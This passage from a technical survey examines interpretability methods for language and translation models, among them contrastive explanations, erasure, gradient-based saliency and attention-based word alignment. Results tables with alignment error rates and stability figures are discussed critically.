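| from | 7.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

"From" has by far the highest plain score but almost no effect on the choice between verbs. "Dog" explains why the model chose "barking" over "crying", and "stop" explains why it chose "barking" over "walking". Yin and Neubig's real maps for this sentence have the same pattern.

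For a classifier with two labels, rescaling the label probabilities already provides most of the benefit of a contrastive explanation. The log-odds of the rescaled probability equal the difference between the two label logits, so the contrastive erasure score is exactly the fall in log-odds from erasing the token. Contrastive explanations add more with four news topics, since the words that favour "business" over "sport" may differ from those that favour it over "world news".

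### Tests of contrastive explanations

Yin and Neubig tested the method on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which a small change makes one sentence ungrammatical. For example, "Katherine can't help herself" is correct and "Katherine can't help himself" is not, and the word that decides this is "Katherine". An explanation scores 1 if it ranks the deciding word first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on. These are some of the averages for GPT-2, with the mean distance from the deciding word to the prediction:

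| Sentence type and distance | Random | Gradient times input, plain | Gradient times input, contrastive | Erasure, plain | Erasure, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a pronoun (2.9 tokens) | 0.718 | 0.468 | 0.791 | 0.764 | 0.964 |
| Verb after a distracting noun (3.9 tokens) | 0.494 | 0.369 | 0.631 | 0.434 | 0.502 |
| Noun after "this" or "those" (1.0 token) | 0.449 | 0.983 | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.363 |

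The full results cover 11 sentence types. In seven, the deciding word is on average at least two tokens from the prediction, and the contrastive versions of erasure and both gradient methods did better than the plain versions on all seven. In the other four, the deciding word nearly always comes directly before the prediction, and both contrastive gradient methods did worse than the plain ones. But always picking the last token would score almost perfectly on those four, so the plain gradients' success there means little.

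The improvement held only partly for GPT-Neo, a model of similar size, where contrastive erasure beat plain erasure in nine of the 11 types but contrastive gradient times input beat the plain version in only three. The test also assumes that the model relies on the word a grammarian would identify, so it is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

In a second experiment, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. They gave 4,000 answers in total.

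| Explanation | Correct guesses | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The contrastive versions improved accuracy by about 1.5 points, which was barely statistically significant. Participants found contrastive erasure useful far more often than plain erasure, but it hardly improved their guesses. When GPT-2 was wrong, they did little better than chance with any of the explanations.

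*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) compares these contrastive methods with two new ones. Both new methods use the fact that a transformer's final logit is a sum of amounts added by its layers. Attention combines vectors from several positions, so its share of the logit can be divided among those positions. Logit credits each amount to the token at that position. But vectors in later layers contain a mixture of tokens, so ALTI-Logit traces the mixture back to the input. If two vectors add 10 and 4 to a logit, and the token "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, ALTI-Logit gives "upon" 5 + 1 = 6.

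On nine of the BLiMP types and two further datasets, both methods' explanations matched the deciding words better than those from contrastive gradients or erasure. The models were versions of GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM with at most 1.5 billion parameters. In one sentence with the subject "report", GPT-2 had to choose between "has" and "have". ALTI-Logit highlighted "report", while the three older methods did not and gave differing results.

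Ferrando and colleagues left out two BLiMP types because a sentence such as "Many people have hidden away" contains two clues to the verb form, "many" and "people". An explanation that highlights "many" may be faithful, but the test would count it as an error.

### Stability when the text changes

The grammar tests check whether an explanation picks out the expected word. The stability study by Zhang and colleagues, from April 2026, instead checks whether leave-one-out's top word survives an edit to the text. They took 200 texts from each of three datasets: short film-review excerpts (SST-2), news items (AG News) and full film reviews (IMDb). They altered each text in six ways:

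- swapping neighbouring characters
- deleting characters
- replacing words with synonyms
- deleting words
- shuffling words within a short stretch
- translating the text into German and back

For the character and word edits, they altered 5%, 10% or 20% of the text. With six models, this made 64,800 comparisons. The table gives the share in which the top word changed:

| Model | Parameters | SST-2 | AG News | IMDb | Average |
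|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 41.3% | 42.2% | 59.0% | 47.5% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 28.2% | 50.4% | 60.7% | 46.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 14.8% | 12.7% | 16.8% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 14.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 14.6% | 5.1% | 15.9% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 10.2% | 3.1% | 11.5% | 8.3% |

The gap between encoders and generative models depends heavily on the kind of edit. After synonym replacement or back-translation, the rates were nearly equal, about 3% for the encoders and 2% for the generative models. After shuffling, they were 69% for the encoders and 22% for the generative models. The formula compares word positions, which could inflate the figures for shuffling and deletion. This cannot explain the whole gap, because typos mostly leave words in place, and the generative models' rate after typos was still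 72% to 74% lower.

A more serious doubt is whether the encoders were trained as classifiers at all. RoBERTa's predicted label stayed the same in 100.0% of comparisons, even though some edits removed a fifth of the words. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a paradox in which the labels are robust but the explanations are unstable. But the paper names only the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which come without a trained classification layer, and it reports neither fine-tuning nor accuracy. A classifier with an untrained final layer could give every text the same label, with tiny differences in probability that rank the words almost arbitrarily. Reporting each model's accuracy would show whether this happened.

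Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their generative models are also far larger than their encoders, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of design from that of size. They also note that a stable explanation can be consistently misleading. They estimate that explaining a prediction takes 64 times as much computation with a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model as with BERT, and 636 times as much with the 70-billion-parameter model.

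### Gradients on Llama 3.1

Gradient methods don't need many runs of the model, but the simple ones may not work well on these models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, March 2026) compares several of them with a new method, LTP, which also uses one forward pass and one backward pass. LTP starts from the label's output vector, whose dot product with the model's final internal vector gives the label's logit. It carries this vector back through the layers, holding some values from the forward pass fixed so that it can treat each layer as linear. It gives half of the weight to the content that moves between positions and half to the attention and gates that control the movement. Each token's score is the dot product of its embedding and the resulting vector at the input, so LTP resembles gradient times input with a modified derivative.

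They tested the rankings on Llama 3.1 8B by replacing embeddings with zeros. For the probability of the correct answer, they subtracted the area under the deletion curve from the area under a curve for keeping only the highest-ranked tokens, so a higher total is better:

| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a paragraph | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
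| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention, averaged over layers | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

For film reviews, the two simplest gradient methods were no better than chance. Jantsch and colleagues point out that the evidence in a review is spread over many words, while a factual answer usually depends on one short passage. Redundancy also makes the test harder. The area under the deletion curve was 84 for random removal and still 69 for LTP, so the label's probability stayed fairly high whatever they removed.

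Gradients seem to contain some information about such classifiers. Huang and Chan, who control how much text each method keeps, found that plain gradients had a small advantage over random scores on film reviews when the researchers kept high-scoring words. When Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA, they found a moderate correlation between gradients and direct interventions.

The ranking also changes between generations of the same model family. For Llama 2 7B on film reviews, the total was 8.7 for the plain gradient, −18.5 for gradient times input and −1.2 for random scores. Averaged attention beat LTP, 31.9 to 26.3.

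LTP explains the label's logit, so it can miss words that help the label only by lowering the logits of competing tokens. Starting the backward pass from the difference between two label vectors, as Yin and Neubig do, would include the effect on one chosen competitor. Each backward step is linear in the vector it carries, so using the difference would take no extra passes.

### Averaging over every possible token

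*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, from May 2026, returns to the problem of what to put in place of an erased token. Like the marginalisation of Kim and colleagues, its method averages over all the tokens that could have stood there. But it takes their likelihoods from the model under explanation instead of a second model such as BERT. For a response $r$ to a prompt $p$, the score of token $i$ is

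$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_w P(w \mid p_{-i})\, P(r \mid p_{i \to w})}$$

A generative model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so it does not directly supply $P(w \mid p_{-i})$, which also depends on the tokens after the gap. Bayes' rule provides it:

$$P(w \mid p_{-i}) \propto P(w \mid p_{<i})\, P(p_{>i} \mid p_{<i}, w)$$

The first factor is the likelihood of $w$ given the earlier tokens, and the second is the likelihood of the rest of the prompt given $w$ and the tokens before it. This method therefore avoids a weakness of the version with BERT, whose explanations changed with the choice of a second language model.

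Pham and colleagues' objection still applies, because the sum includes the original token. The upper limit on $A_i$ is $-\log P(p_i \mid p_{-i})$, which is close to zero for a token that the context makes almost certain. The paper's results fit this, since the tokens with scores near zero were mostly easy to guess from the rest of the prompt.

The paper compared its scores with occlusion, LIME, gradient times input and two other methods, using comprehensiveness, sufficiency, deletion curves and a measure of how well the scores predict the effect of random changes. Its method usually did better than the others or came close, but it did not clearly beat occlusion. The deletion test also replaced tokens instead of removing them, which is similar to what the new method does. The comparison covered only seven prompts and six models with at most about 1.7 billion parameters, and it tested text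 generation, not classification.

Summing over every possible replacement for each token takes much more computation than occlusion. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, so a 40-token prompt requires about two million variants, compared with 41 runs for leave-one-out. The paper suggests summing over only the most likely replacements, but leaves this for future work.

### Cheaper leave-one-out

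Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, instead reduce the cost of leave-one-out itself. They measure how far the log-probability of a response falls when a sentence or paragraph is missing from the text that the model received. Their target was Llama 3.1 70B answering questions about documents, and they combined several shortcuts:

- **Caching.** Text before the erased part is unchanged, so the program can reuse the results it has already computed for it. In theory this halves the work. In practice it made the calculation 1.6 times as fast.
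- **Groups first.** The program erases whole paragraphs, keeps those with the largest effects, and then erases single sentences within them. The effect of erasing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of the effects of its sentences.
- **A smaller model.** A model from the same family scores the large model's response. The correlation with the large model's scores was 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 for one with 1 billion.
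- **A shortlist.** The small model selects the most promising parts, and the large model scores only those. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten included 85% of the parts with unusually high scores in the large model.

Together, the shortcuts made the calculation more than 300 times as fast, while agreement with the passages that people had marked as important fell by only 10%. However, that figure measures plausibility, and agreement with the large model's own leave-one-out scores fell more.

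Caching could save far more computation for a prompted classifier. If the same 30-token review follows 500 tokens of instructions and examples, and the label comes directly after the review, the 31 runs process about 16,400 tokens without caching. With caching, the model processes the instructions and examples once and, for each erasure, recomputes only the tokens after the erased one. This reduces the total to 965 tokens, about a seventeenth as many, and the scores are the same apart from rounding.

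The other shortcuts carry more risk. A smaller model may rely on different words than the large one, although the shortlist reduces this problem because the large model does the final scoring. Starting with groups can fail on a mixed review. If a paragraph contains strong praise and an equally strong complaint, erasing the whole paragraph may leave the class probability unchanged, and the program would discard it without testing the praise and the complaint separately. Liu and colleagues tested question answering, where a few sentences usually contain the answer, and did not test single words or sentiment.

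## Word alignment from gradients in machine translation

A translation network produces its output one token at a time, and choosing each token is a classification. The classes are the tokens of the target vocabulary, and the input is the source sentence together with the words translated so far. For a source sentence $x$ and a translation $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole translation is the product of the probabilities of these choices:

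$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Each target word can have its own saliency map over the source sentence. Linking each target word to the source word with the highest score in its map gives a word alignment. When a network translates "Wir glauben nicht" as "We do not believe", the map for "believe" should peak at "glauben" and the map for "not" at "nicht".

Sundararajan and colleagues produced a word alignment with integrated gradients in 2017. For the English sentence "good morning ladies and gentlemen", they attributed the German output "und" mostly to "and". They printed this one example and did not measure how often the attributions were right.

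Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, mention practical uses of word alignments, such as carrying highlighting and other formatting over to the right words of a translation and using a dictionary to improve the translation of rare words. Alignment also suits research on explanations because people have already linked the words of several hundred sentence pairs by hand.

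### Sure links, possible links and the error rate

Aligning words by hand is often ambiguous, especially in idioms and free translations. Och and Ney (2003), in *Comparison of Statistical Alignment Models*, therefore had annotators mark clear links as "sure" and ambiguous ones as "possible". Every sure link also counts as possible. If $A$ is the set of links that a method proposes, $S$ the set of sure links and $P$ the set of possible links, the alignment error rate is

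$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Suppose a sentence has four sure links, and a method proposes five links that include three of them. Four of the five proposals are among the possible links. The AER is then $1 - (3 + 4)/(5 + 4) = 0.22$, which most papers print as 22. AER penalizes the missed sure link and the proposal that was not a possible link, but it does not penalize leaving out a link that was only possible.

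When two annotators disagree, Och and Ney keep a link as sure only if both marked it sure, and as possible if either marked it possible. Under this rule, each annotator's own sure links have an AER of zero, so the measure does not penalize a method for agreeing with one annotator over the other.

*Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation* (Fraser and Marcu, 2007) demonstrates a flaw in the AER with two imaginary alignments. Each proposes 100 links, and there are 100 sure links to find. The first alignment finds 50 sure links, and its other 50 proposals are wrong. The second finds only 25 sure links, but 75 of its proposals are at least possible. Both have an AER of 0.5, although the second misses three quarters of the sure links. A method can thus get a good AER by proposing only a few safe links, and Fraser and Marcu recommend abandoning the measure.

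Error rates are also hard to compare across test sets. Fraser and Marcu's French-English set has 4,376 sure links and 19,222 possible ones, so many different proposals are acceptable. This may be one reason French-English error rates are usually far lower than German-English ones.

### Attention and the word not yet chosen

Older, statistical translation systems needed word alignments as a processing step. Neural systems do not, so researchers who want an alignment have to extract it, and they usually took it from the attention weights. At each step, the decoder, which writes the translation, attends to the vectors that the encoder has computed for the source tokens. The weights from each step resemble a row of an alignment table and require no extra computation.

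Ding and colleagues object that the network computes attention weights before it chooses the target word. An English translation of the German sentence "Gestern kam sie" could begin with "Yesterday", which corresponds to "gestern", or "She", which corresponds to "sie". The attention weights at the first step are the same either way, so they cannot give the right link for both words. A gradient can give the right link for each, because back-propagation starts from the probability of one particular word, and a different word gives different derivatives.

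The objection shows that attention must sometimes give the wrong alignment, but not how often. If a network is almost certain to output "Yesterday" next, most of its attention may already be on "gestern".

Zenkel and colleagues make the same point about attention but draw a different conclusion. They added a layer to the network that predicts the target word from the source vectors alone, then adjusted its attention weights by gradient descent to make the actual target word more probable. Three small adjustments lowered the German-English AER from 31.5 to 26.6. Their method requires training the extra layer, while Ding and colleagues wanted to explain a translation network without changing it.

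### Three networks and three language pairs

Ding and colleagues computed gradient times input for the probability of each target word, along with a SmoothGrad version that used 30 noisy copies and a noise level of 0.15. They compared these scores with attention weights and with the mean absolute derivative that Li and colleagues used in 2015. They also averaged attention weights over noisy copies to check whether noise alone would improve any method.

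They trained three kinds of network: an LSTM with attention, a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words in successive layers, and a Transformer. The training data were 1.9 million sentence pairs for German and English, 1.1 million for French and English and 0.4 million for Romanian and English. The test sets contained 508, 447 and 248 pairs, respectively, with word links drawn by hand. They trained a network for each translation direction and also merged the links from both directions of each language pair.

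The human links belong to human translations, which a network would rarely reproduce word for word. Ding and colleagues dealt with this in two ways:

- **Forced decoding.** They fed the human translation to the network word by word, computed the saliency of each word and compared the result with the human links. The network may consider some of these words very unlikely, which can make the scores noisy.
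- **Free decoding.** They let the network translate for itself. No human links existed for these translations, so they used links from fast-align, a statistical alignment program, as the reference.

These are the error rates for translation from German to English with forced decoding:

| Method | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Attention, averaged over noisy copies | 40.2 | 47.3 | 55.8 |
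| Mean absolute derivative | 39.0 | 41.0 | 51.1 |
| Mean absolute derivative, smoothed | 40.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
| Gradient times input | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Gradient times input, smoothed | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

For comparison, fast-align had an AER of 28.4 and GIZA++, an older and more elaborate statistical program, had 21.0. Both programs use large numbers of sentence pairs to learn which words correspond. They do not use the translation network, so their links do not explain it.

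Smoothed gradient times input beat attention by 11 to 17 points on all three networks. For the convolutional network, it was slightly better than fast-align, a program built for alignment. With the two directions merged, it beat fast-align on all three language pairs and was close to GIZA++ on two of them:

| Method | German | French | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, attention | 37.5 | 22.0 | 39.1 |
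| Convolutional, smoothed gradient times input | 22.3 | 8.5 | 27.2 |
| Transformer, attention | 42.3 | 33.8 | 43.3 |
| Transformer, smoothed gradient times input | 29.0 | 15.3 | 32.7 |
| fast-align | 27.0 | 10.5 | 32.1 |
| GIZA++ | 21.4 | 5.9 | 27.9 |

Ding and colleagues report a lead over fast-align of up to 8.7 points, measured on Romanian against a version of fast-align that had not processed the test sentences beforehand. The lead over the ordinary version is 4.9 points. The convolutional network's smoothed scores, without merging, beat ordinary fast-align in only three of the six directions.

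The error rates with free decoding were mostly lower. From German to English, the convolutional network's AER was 27.4 with attention and 13.7 with smoothed gradient times input, and the Transformer's was 50.2 and 26.6. Ding and colleagues suggest that this is because a network is most confident about the words it chooses itself, and because its translations are more literal than human ones and so easier to align. These figures measure agreement with fast-align, which itself makes many mistakes, so they are better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for how accurate each one is.

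The convolutional network generally had the lowest error rates and the Transformer the highest, even though Ding and colleagues say the Transformer translates better than the LSTM. A network that translates better does not necessarily produce explanations that match human links more closely.

### What the sign contributes

A human annotator links "believe" only to the source word it translates. A source word that makes the model less likely to produce "believe" should therefore get no link, however strong its effect. Gradient times input can rule out such a word because its scores can be negative.

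One of the test sentences is "Wir glauben nicht, daß wir nur Rosinen herauspicken sollten", translated as "We do not believe that we should cherry-pick." The translation leaves out "nur" ("only"). In the convolutional network, the mean absolute derivative gave "nur" a high score for several English words, including "should". Gradient times input gave "nur" a large negative score for "should", so the two words could not be aligned.

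Keeping the sign helps less than this example suggests. From German to English, smoothed gradient times input beat the smoothed mean absolute derivative by 13.4 points on the convolutional network and by 8.0 on the LSTM, but the two were equal on the Transformer. Over all six directions on the Transformer, the mean absolute derivative was better in three, gradient times input was better in two, and they tied in one.

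Without smoothing, gradient times input was much worse than the mean absolute derivative on both the LSTM and the Transformer. Noisy gradients would explain this. Noise can easily make a positive dot product negative, which moves the right word from the top of the ranking to the bottom, but the mean absolute derivative may still show that the word matters.

Only one of the two formulas multiplies the gradient by the embedding, so they differ in more than the sign. Testing the absolute value of gradient times input would have separated the two effects, but Ding and colleagues do not report this test.

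### Why the Transformer needs noise

Smoothing lowered the AER of gradient times input from 33.1 to 27.3 on the convolutional network and from 77.7 to 36.4 on the Transformer. Ding and colleagues conclude that the Transformer is so nonlinear that the derivative at a single point is almost always a poor guide to what happens further away.

In the example sentence, "wir" had a very low score for "we" on the Transformer without noise, but the highest score of all the source words with noise. Smoothing therefore revealed a link that the original gradient had missed, rather than only removing speckle from a roughly correct map. Too little noise left the map poor, and too much made the links almost random.

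Averaging attention over the same noisy copies raised the alignment error rate (AER) of all three networks on German-to-English translation, so adding noise does not improve every alignment method.

Methods that concentrated their scores on fewer source words were not more accurate. Ding and colleagues measured how widely each method spreads its scores using entropy, which is zero if one word gets the whole score. The Transformer's attention had a lower entropy than the convolutional network's (1.73 against 2.09) but a higher error rate. Smoothing raised the entropy of the Transformer's gradient scores from 1.91 to 2.76 and halved their error rate.

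Ding and colleagues had no separate hand-aligned data for tuning, so they chose the noise level and the number of copies using the Transformer on 30 of the 508 German-English test sentences. They kept these sentences in the test and marked the affected results, including the 36.4. The effect is probably small, because the SmoothGrad paper had already recommended the noise level they chose, and the same settings also worked on the other networks and languages. Thirty sentences could not account for a difference of 41 points, though they could affect a close comparison such as the tie between the two smoothed methods.

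### The right layer and the right step

Attention weights can avoid the objection if they are taken one step later. The decoder receives each word it produces as input for the next step. In *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) therefore take the link for "believe" from the attention weights computed while the network is choosing the following word, because those weights can depend on "believe".

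The layer matters as much as the step. A Transformer's decoder has several layers, each with its own attention to the source sentence. With the later step, Chen and colleagues found these error rates from German to English:

| Decoder layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AER | 31.5 | 22.7 | 20.9 | 55.7 | 80.5 | 81.5 |

They attribute the pattern to what the decoder's vectors represent. In the lower layers, a vector mainly represents the word the decoder has just received, and in the higher layers it increasingly represents the next word, so attention in layer 6 is already directed at the source of that next word. Averaging the weights over all layers gave an AER of 54.7, which would have made attention look useless.

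Choosing the layer with the lowest error rate would require word links made by humans. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues train a second network to translate in the opposite direction, compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other, and choose the pair whose alignments agree best. This was layer 3 in both directions, which also had the lowest error rate when checked against the human links.

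| Method | German to English | German, merged | French, merged | Romanian, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, same step, next-to-last layer | 33.3 | 28.1 | 16.0 | 30.9 |
| Smoothed gradient times input | 36.4 | 29.0 | 15.3 | 32.7 |
| Attention, one step later, layer 3 | 20.9 | 17.9 | 6.6 | 23.9 |
| GIZA++ | 18.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 | 26.0 |

With the right layer and step, attention beat smoothed gradients by 8.7 to 11.1 points on the merged alignments and came close to or beat GIZA++. GIZA++ scored 18.8 here, better than its 21.0 in the earlier comparison, so the results of even the standard tools depend on the set-up. Attention needs one forward pass per sentence, while SmoothGrad needs a forward and a backward pass for each of 30 copies.

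Ding and colleagues took the Transformer's attention from the last layer and got an AER of 53.4. In the top row of the table, attention from the next-to-last layer, without any change of step, has an AER of 33.3, which is better than their smoothed gradients. That layer has some advantage because an earlier study picked it by its error rate on the test set. The choice of layer may also not fully explain the difference, since Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, also used the next-to-last layer, the fifth of six, and got an average of 47.7 over five German-English networks. Because the attention baseline varies by 20 points between papers, it is hard to say how much gradients improve on attention in a Transformer. The evidence for gradients is firmer on the convolutional network, where they had a large lead with and without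 smoothing.

Selecting the right attention remains useful in current systems. *AlignAtt4LLM (2026)* uses attention in a generative language model to translate speech before the speaker has finished. Such a model has no separate attention to the source, and on a set of diagnostic examples, 81% of its attention went to parts of the prompt outside the source text. For each language pair, the system therefore uses only the eight attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation within a layer) that agreed best with word links supplied by GPT-5-mini.

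Dedicated programs are now the better choice for someone who only wants accurate links. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare several in *OmniAlign*, using 208 of the German-English test pairs. BinaryAlign, which uses a separately trained model for each language pair, had an AER of 7.8, their own multilingual program had 11.0, and GIZA++ had 20.6. Both newer programs learned from human links, and neither explains how a translation network chose its words.

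### Human links and the network's reasons

Taking the alignment from attention one step later, when the decoder already has "believe" as input, lowers the error rate but explains less about the output. Attention to "glauben" at that step shows that the network can match the two words, but not that "glauben" made it choose "believe". Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) make this criticism in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*. Gradient times input at least starts from the probability of the output word being explained.

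Ferrando and Costa-jussà also show that a wrong link can accurately reflect how the network works. In the best layer of their Transformer, 60.6% of the attention errors linked a target word to the end-of-sentence marker or the final full stop. The network had given one of these tokens a vector of almost zero length, so attending to it contributed almost nothing. They conclude that the network attends to such a token when predicting the next word requires little information from the source sentence, for example because the earlier target words already determine it. A human annotator would never draw that link, so the AER counts it as an error.

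Attention weights can mislead for the same reason, since a large weight on a vector close to zero contributes little. Ferrando and colleagues measured how much each weighted source vector contributed to the layer's output. Using these contributions instead of the attention weights lowered the average AER from 47.7 to 38.8. They warn, however, that faithfulness and agreement with human links do not imply each other.

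Ding and colleagues themselves advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods. A wrong link can have three causes: the network may not have learned the correspondence, the saliency method may have failed to reveal it, or the human links may be ambiguous. The AER combines all three, and the experiment could not separate them. Ding and colleagues recommend simpler tasks with a clear answer, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. Yin and Neubig later used tasks of this kind to test contrastive explanations.

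The warning also limits what their own results show. An AER of 27.3 is good evidence that the convolutional network had learned many word correspondences, because random scores would almost never match human links so well. The remaining errors are a poor measure of how unfaithful the scores are. A poor AER such as the 77.7 is more informative when another method does much better on the same network, as smoothed gradients did, because the network must then have learned correspondences that the first method missed.

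In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (March 2026) tried to evaluate saliency maps without human links. They computed the maps for a trained translation network, the teacher, and added them to the attention of a new network, the student, reasoning that better explanations should help the student more. When the teacher was small, maps from attention, Value Zeroing and gradient times activation at the encoder's last layer helped most, while those from plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients helped less. With a larger teacher, attention maps lost much of their advantage and made German-English translations worse in three of the four ways of adding them.

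This test may itself favour maps that resemble attention, because the student uses the maps inside its attention. In a further experiment, Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that maps helped more if another Transformer could easily learn to reproduce them, and that attention maps were the easiest to reproduce. They also reduced every gradient method to the length of a vector, which removes the sign, and did not include SmoothGrad. The low ranking of gradient times input therefore does not apply to the signed and smoothed scores that worked best for Ding and colleagues.

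## Word alignment from erasure in machine translation

Erasure can align words without derivatives or added noise: remove a source word and see which target words become less probable. Li, Li and colleagues (2019) call this prediction difference in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*. (The first author, Xintong Li, is not the Jiwei Li of the 2016 erasure paper.)

### One source word at a time

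Let $x$ be the source sentence, $x_{-j}$ the same sentence with word $j$ erased, and $y_{<t}$ the part of the translation before target word $y_t$. The score that links target word $t$ to source word $j$ is

$$R(t, j) = P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{-j})$$

1. Run the network on the source sentence with the translation fixed, and record the probability of every target word.
2. Erase one source word, keep the translation as it is, and record the probabilities again.
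3. Do the same for each of the other source words.
4. Link each target word to the source word whose erasure lowers its probability most.

With invented probabilities, "Wir glauben nicht" and "We do not believe" could give this table:

| Source sentence | We | do | not | believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Without "Wir" | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Without "glauben" | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
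| Without "nicht" | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.82 |

"We" is aligned with "Wir", "believe" with "glauben", and both "do" and "not" with "nicht". English needs "do" here only because the sentence is negative, so linking it to "nicht" is a sensible explanation for the choice of "nicht". A human annotator might still link "do" to "glauben" or leave it unlinked.

One run gives the probabilities of all the target words, so a 20-word source sentence takes 21 runs regardless of the length of its translation. A gradient method needs a separate backward pass for each target word, and SmoothGrad multiplies the number of passes by the number of noisy copies. As with leave-one-out on a classifier, using log-probability instead of probability would not change the ranking, so the links would stay the same.

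When words are split into several tokens, Li and colleagues average the scores over the tokens of a target word and add them up over the tokens of a source word. Adding up the scores from separate erasures is not the same as erasing the whole word, since the remaining tokens may be enough to identify it.

### Random words or a zero vector

Li and colleagues tried two replacements for the erased word. One was a word drawn at random from the source language, with common words drawn more often, and they averaged the result over several draws. This is a simplified form of marginalisation that ignores the surrounding words. It therefore rarely puts the original word back, but it often produces nonsense. The other replacement was a vector of zeros. These are the alignment error rates (AER, lower is better) from Chinese to English:

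| Replacement | AER |
|---|---|
| 1 random word | 44.92 |
| 2 random words | 43.30 |
| 4 random words | 42.42 |
| 20 random words | 41.83 |
| 50 random words | 41.73 |
| Zero vector | 41.77 |

The zero vector did as well as 50 random words with a fiftieth of the computation. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because dropout sets random parts of the network to zero during training, so the network has already been trained with zeros in its input. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because ordinary dropout zeroes scattered numbers rather than a word's whole embedding. Training the same network without dropout would test this explanation.

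### Error rates on human and machine translations

The networks were six-layer Transformers trained on 1.8 million Chinese-English and 4.5 million German-English sentence pairs. Li and colleagues fed them human translations and compared the links with those that people had drawn:

| Method | Chinese to English | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, average | 56.44 | 74.59 |
| Attention, best layer | 45.22 | 53.98 |
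| Co-occurrence of words in the training data | 65.66 | 52.95 |
| Prediction difference | 41.77 | 42.81 |
| Trained alignment model | 38.88 | 39.25 |
| fast-align | 36.57 | 26.58 |

Prediction difference beat attention in both languages. For German, even the best layer of attention was no better than counting which words tend to appear in the same sentence pairs. The German average is the mean of the six layers' error rates, but the same calculation for Chinese gives 66.90, so the printed 56.44 may be a misprint. These figures understate how well attention can align words, since Chen and colleagues later got an AER of 20.9 from it for German to English by choosing the right layer and step.

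The trained alignment model is a matrix of about a million weights that uses the translation network's internal vectors to score pairs of words. Li and colleagues trained only this matrix, treating fast-align's links as the correct answers. On Chinese, its alignment error rate (AER) fell from 54.50 with a one-layer translation network to 38.40 with a four-layer one, which also translated better. The deeper network's vectors evidently contain more information about which words correspond, but this doesn't show that the network used that information to choose its output. Some of the matrix's accuracy also comes from fast-align.

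The methods ranked differently on the network's own translations. Li and colleagues had people draw word links for 200 sentences that the network had translated from Chinese. Prediction difference had an AER of 20.44, fast-align 25.23 and the trained model 29.77. These figures are not comparable with those in the table because the translations are different, but the change in ranking is informative.

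This probably has to do with how likely the network considered the words. If a human translator's word has a probability of only 0.02, erasing a source word can lower it by at most 0.02, so small side effects of the erasure can decide which source word ranks first. As expected, the AER generally fell as the probability of the target word rose. The result on the network's own translations is more relevant to explaining the network, though it comes from a small sample in one language pair.

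### Source-driven and target-driven words

Because each prediction also depends on the translation so far, Li and colleagues erased earlier target words in the same way. If $R_o(t, k)$ is the fall in the probability of target word $t$ when earlier target word $k$ is missing, then a word is source-driven if

$$\max_j R(t, j) > \max_k R_o(t, k)$$

and target-driven if the inequality points the other way. About 70% of the words were source-driven. The two groups had very different error rates:

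| Target words | Chinese, prediction difference | Chinese, fast-align | German, prediction difference | German, fast-align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41.77 | 36.57 | 42.81 | 27.05 |
| Source-driven | 32.97 | 31.02 | 33.86 | 22.56 |
| Target-driven | 63.28 | 50.80 | 65.24 | 38.48 |

(The paper gives fast-align's overall figure for German as 26.58 in one table and 27.05 in another.)

Source-driven words were aligned better when their largest source effect exceeded their largest target effect by a wider margin. For Chinese words with a margin of more than 0.1, the AER was 21.38. For words whose largest target effect was greater by more than 0.1, the AER was 64.13, slightly worse than for target-driven words as a whole.

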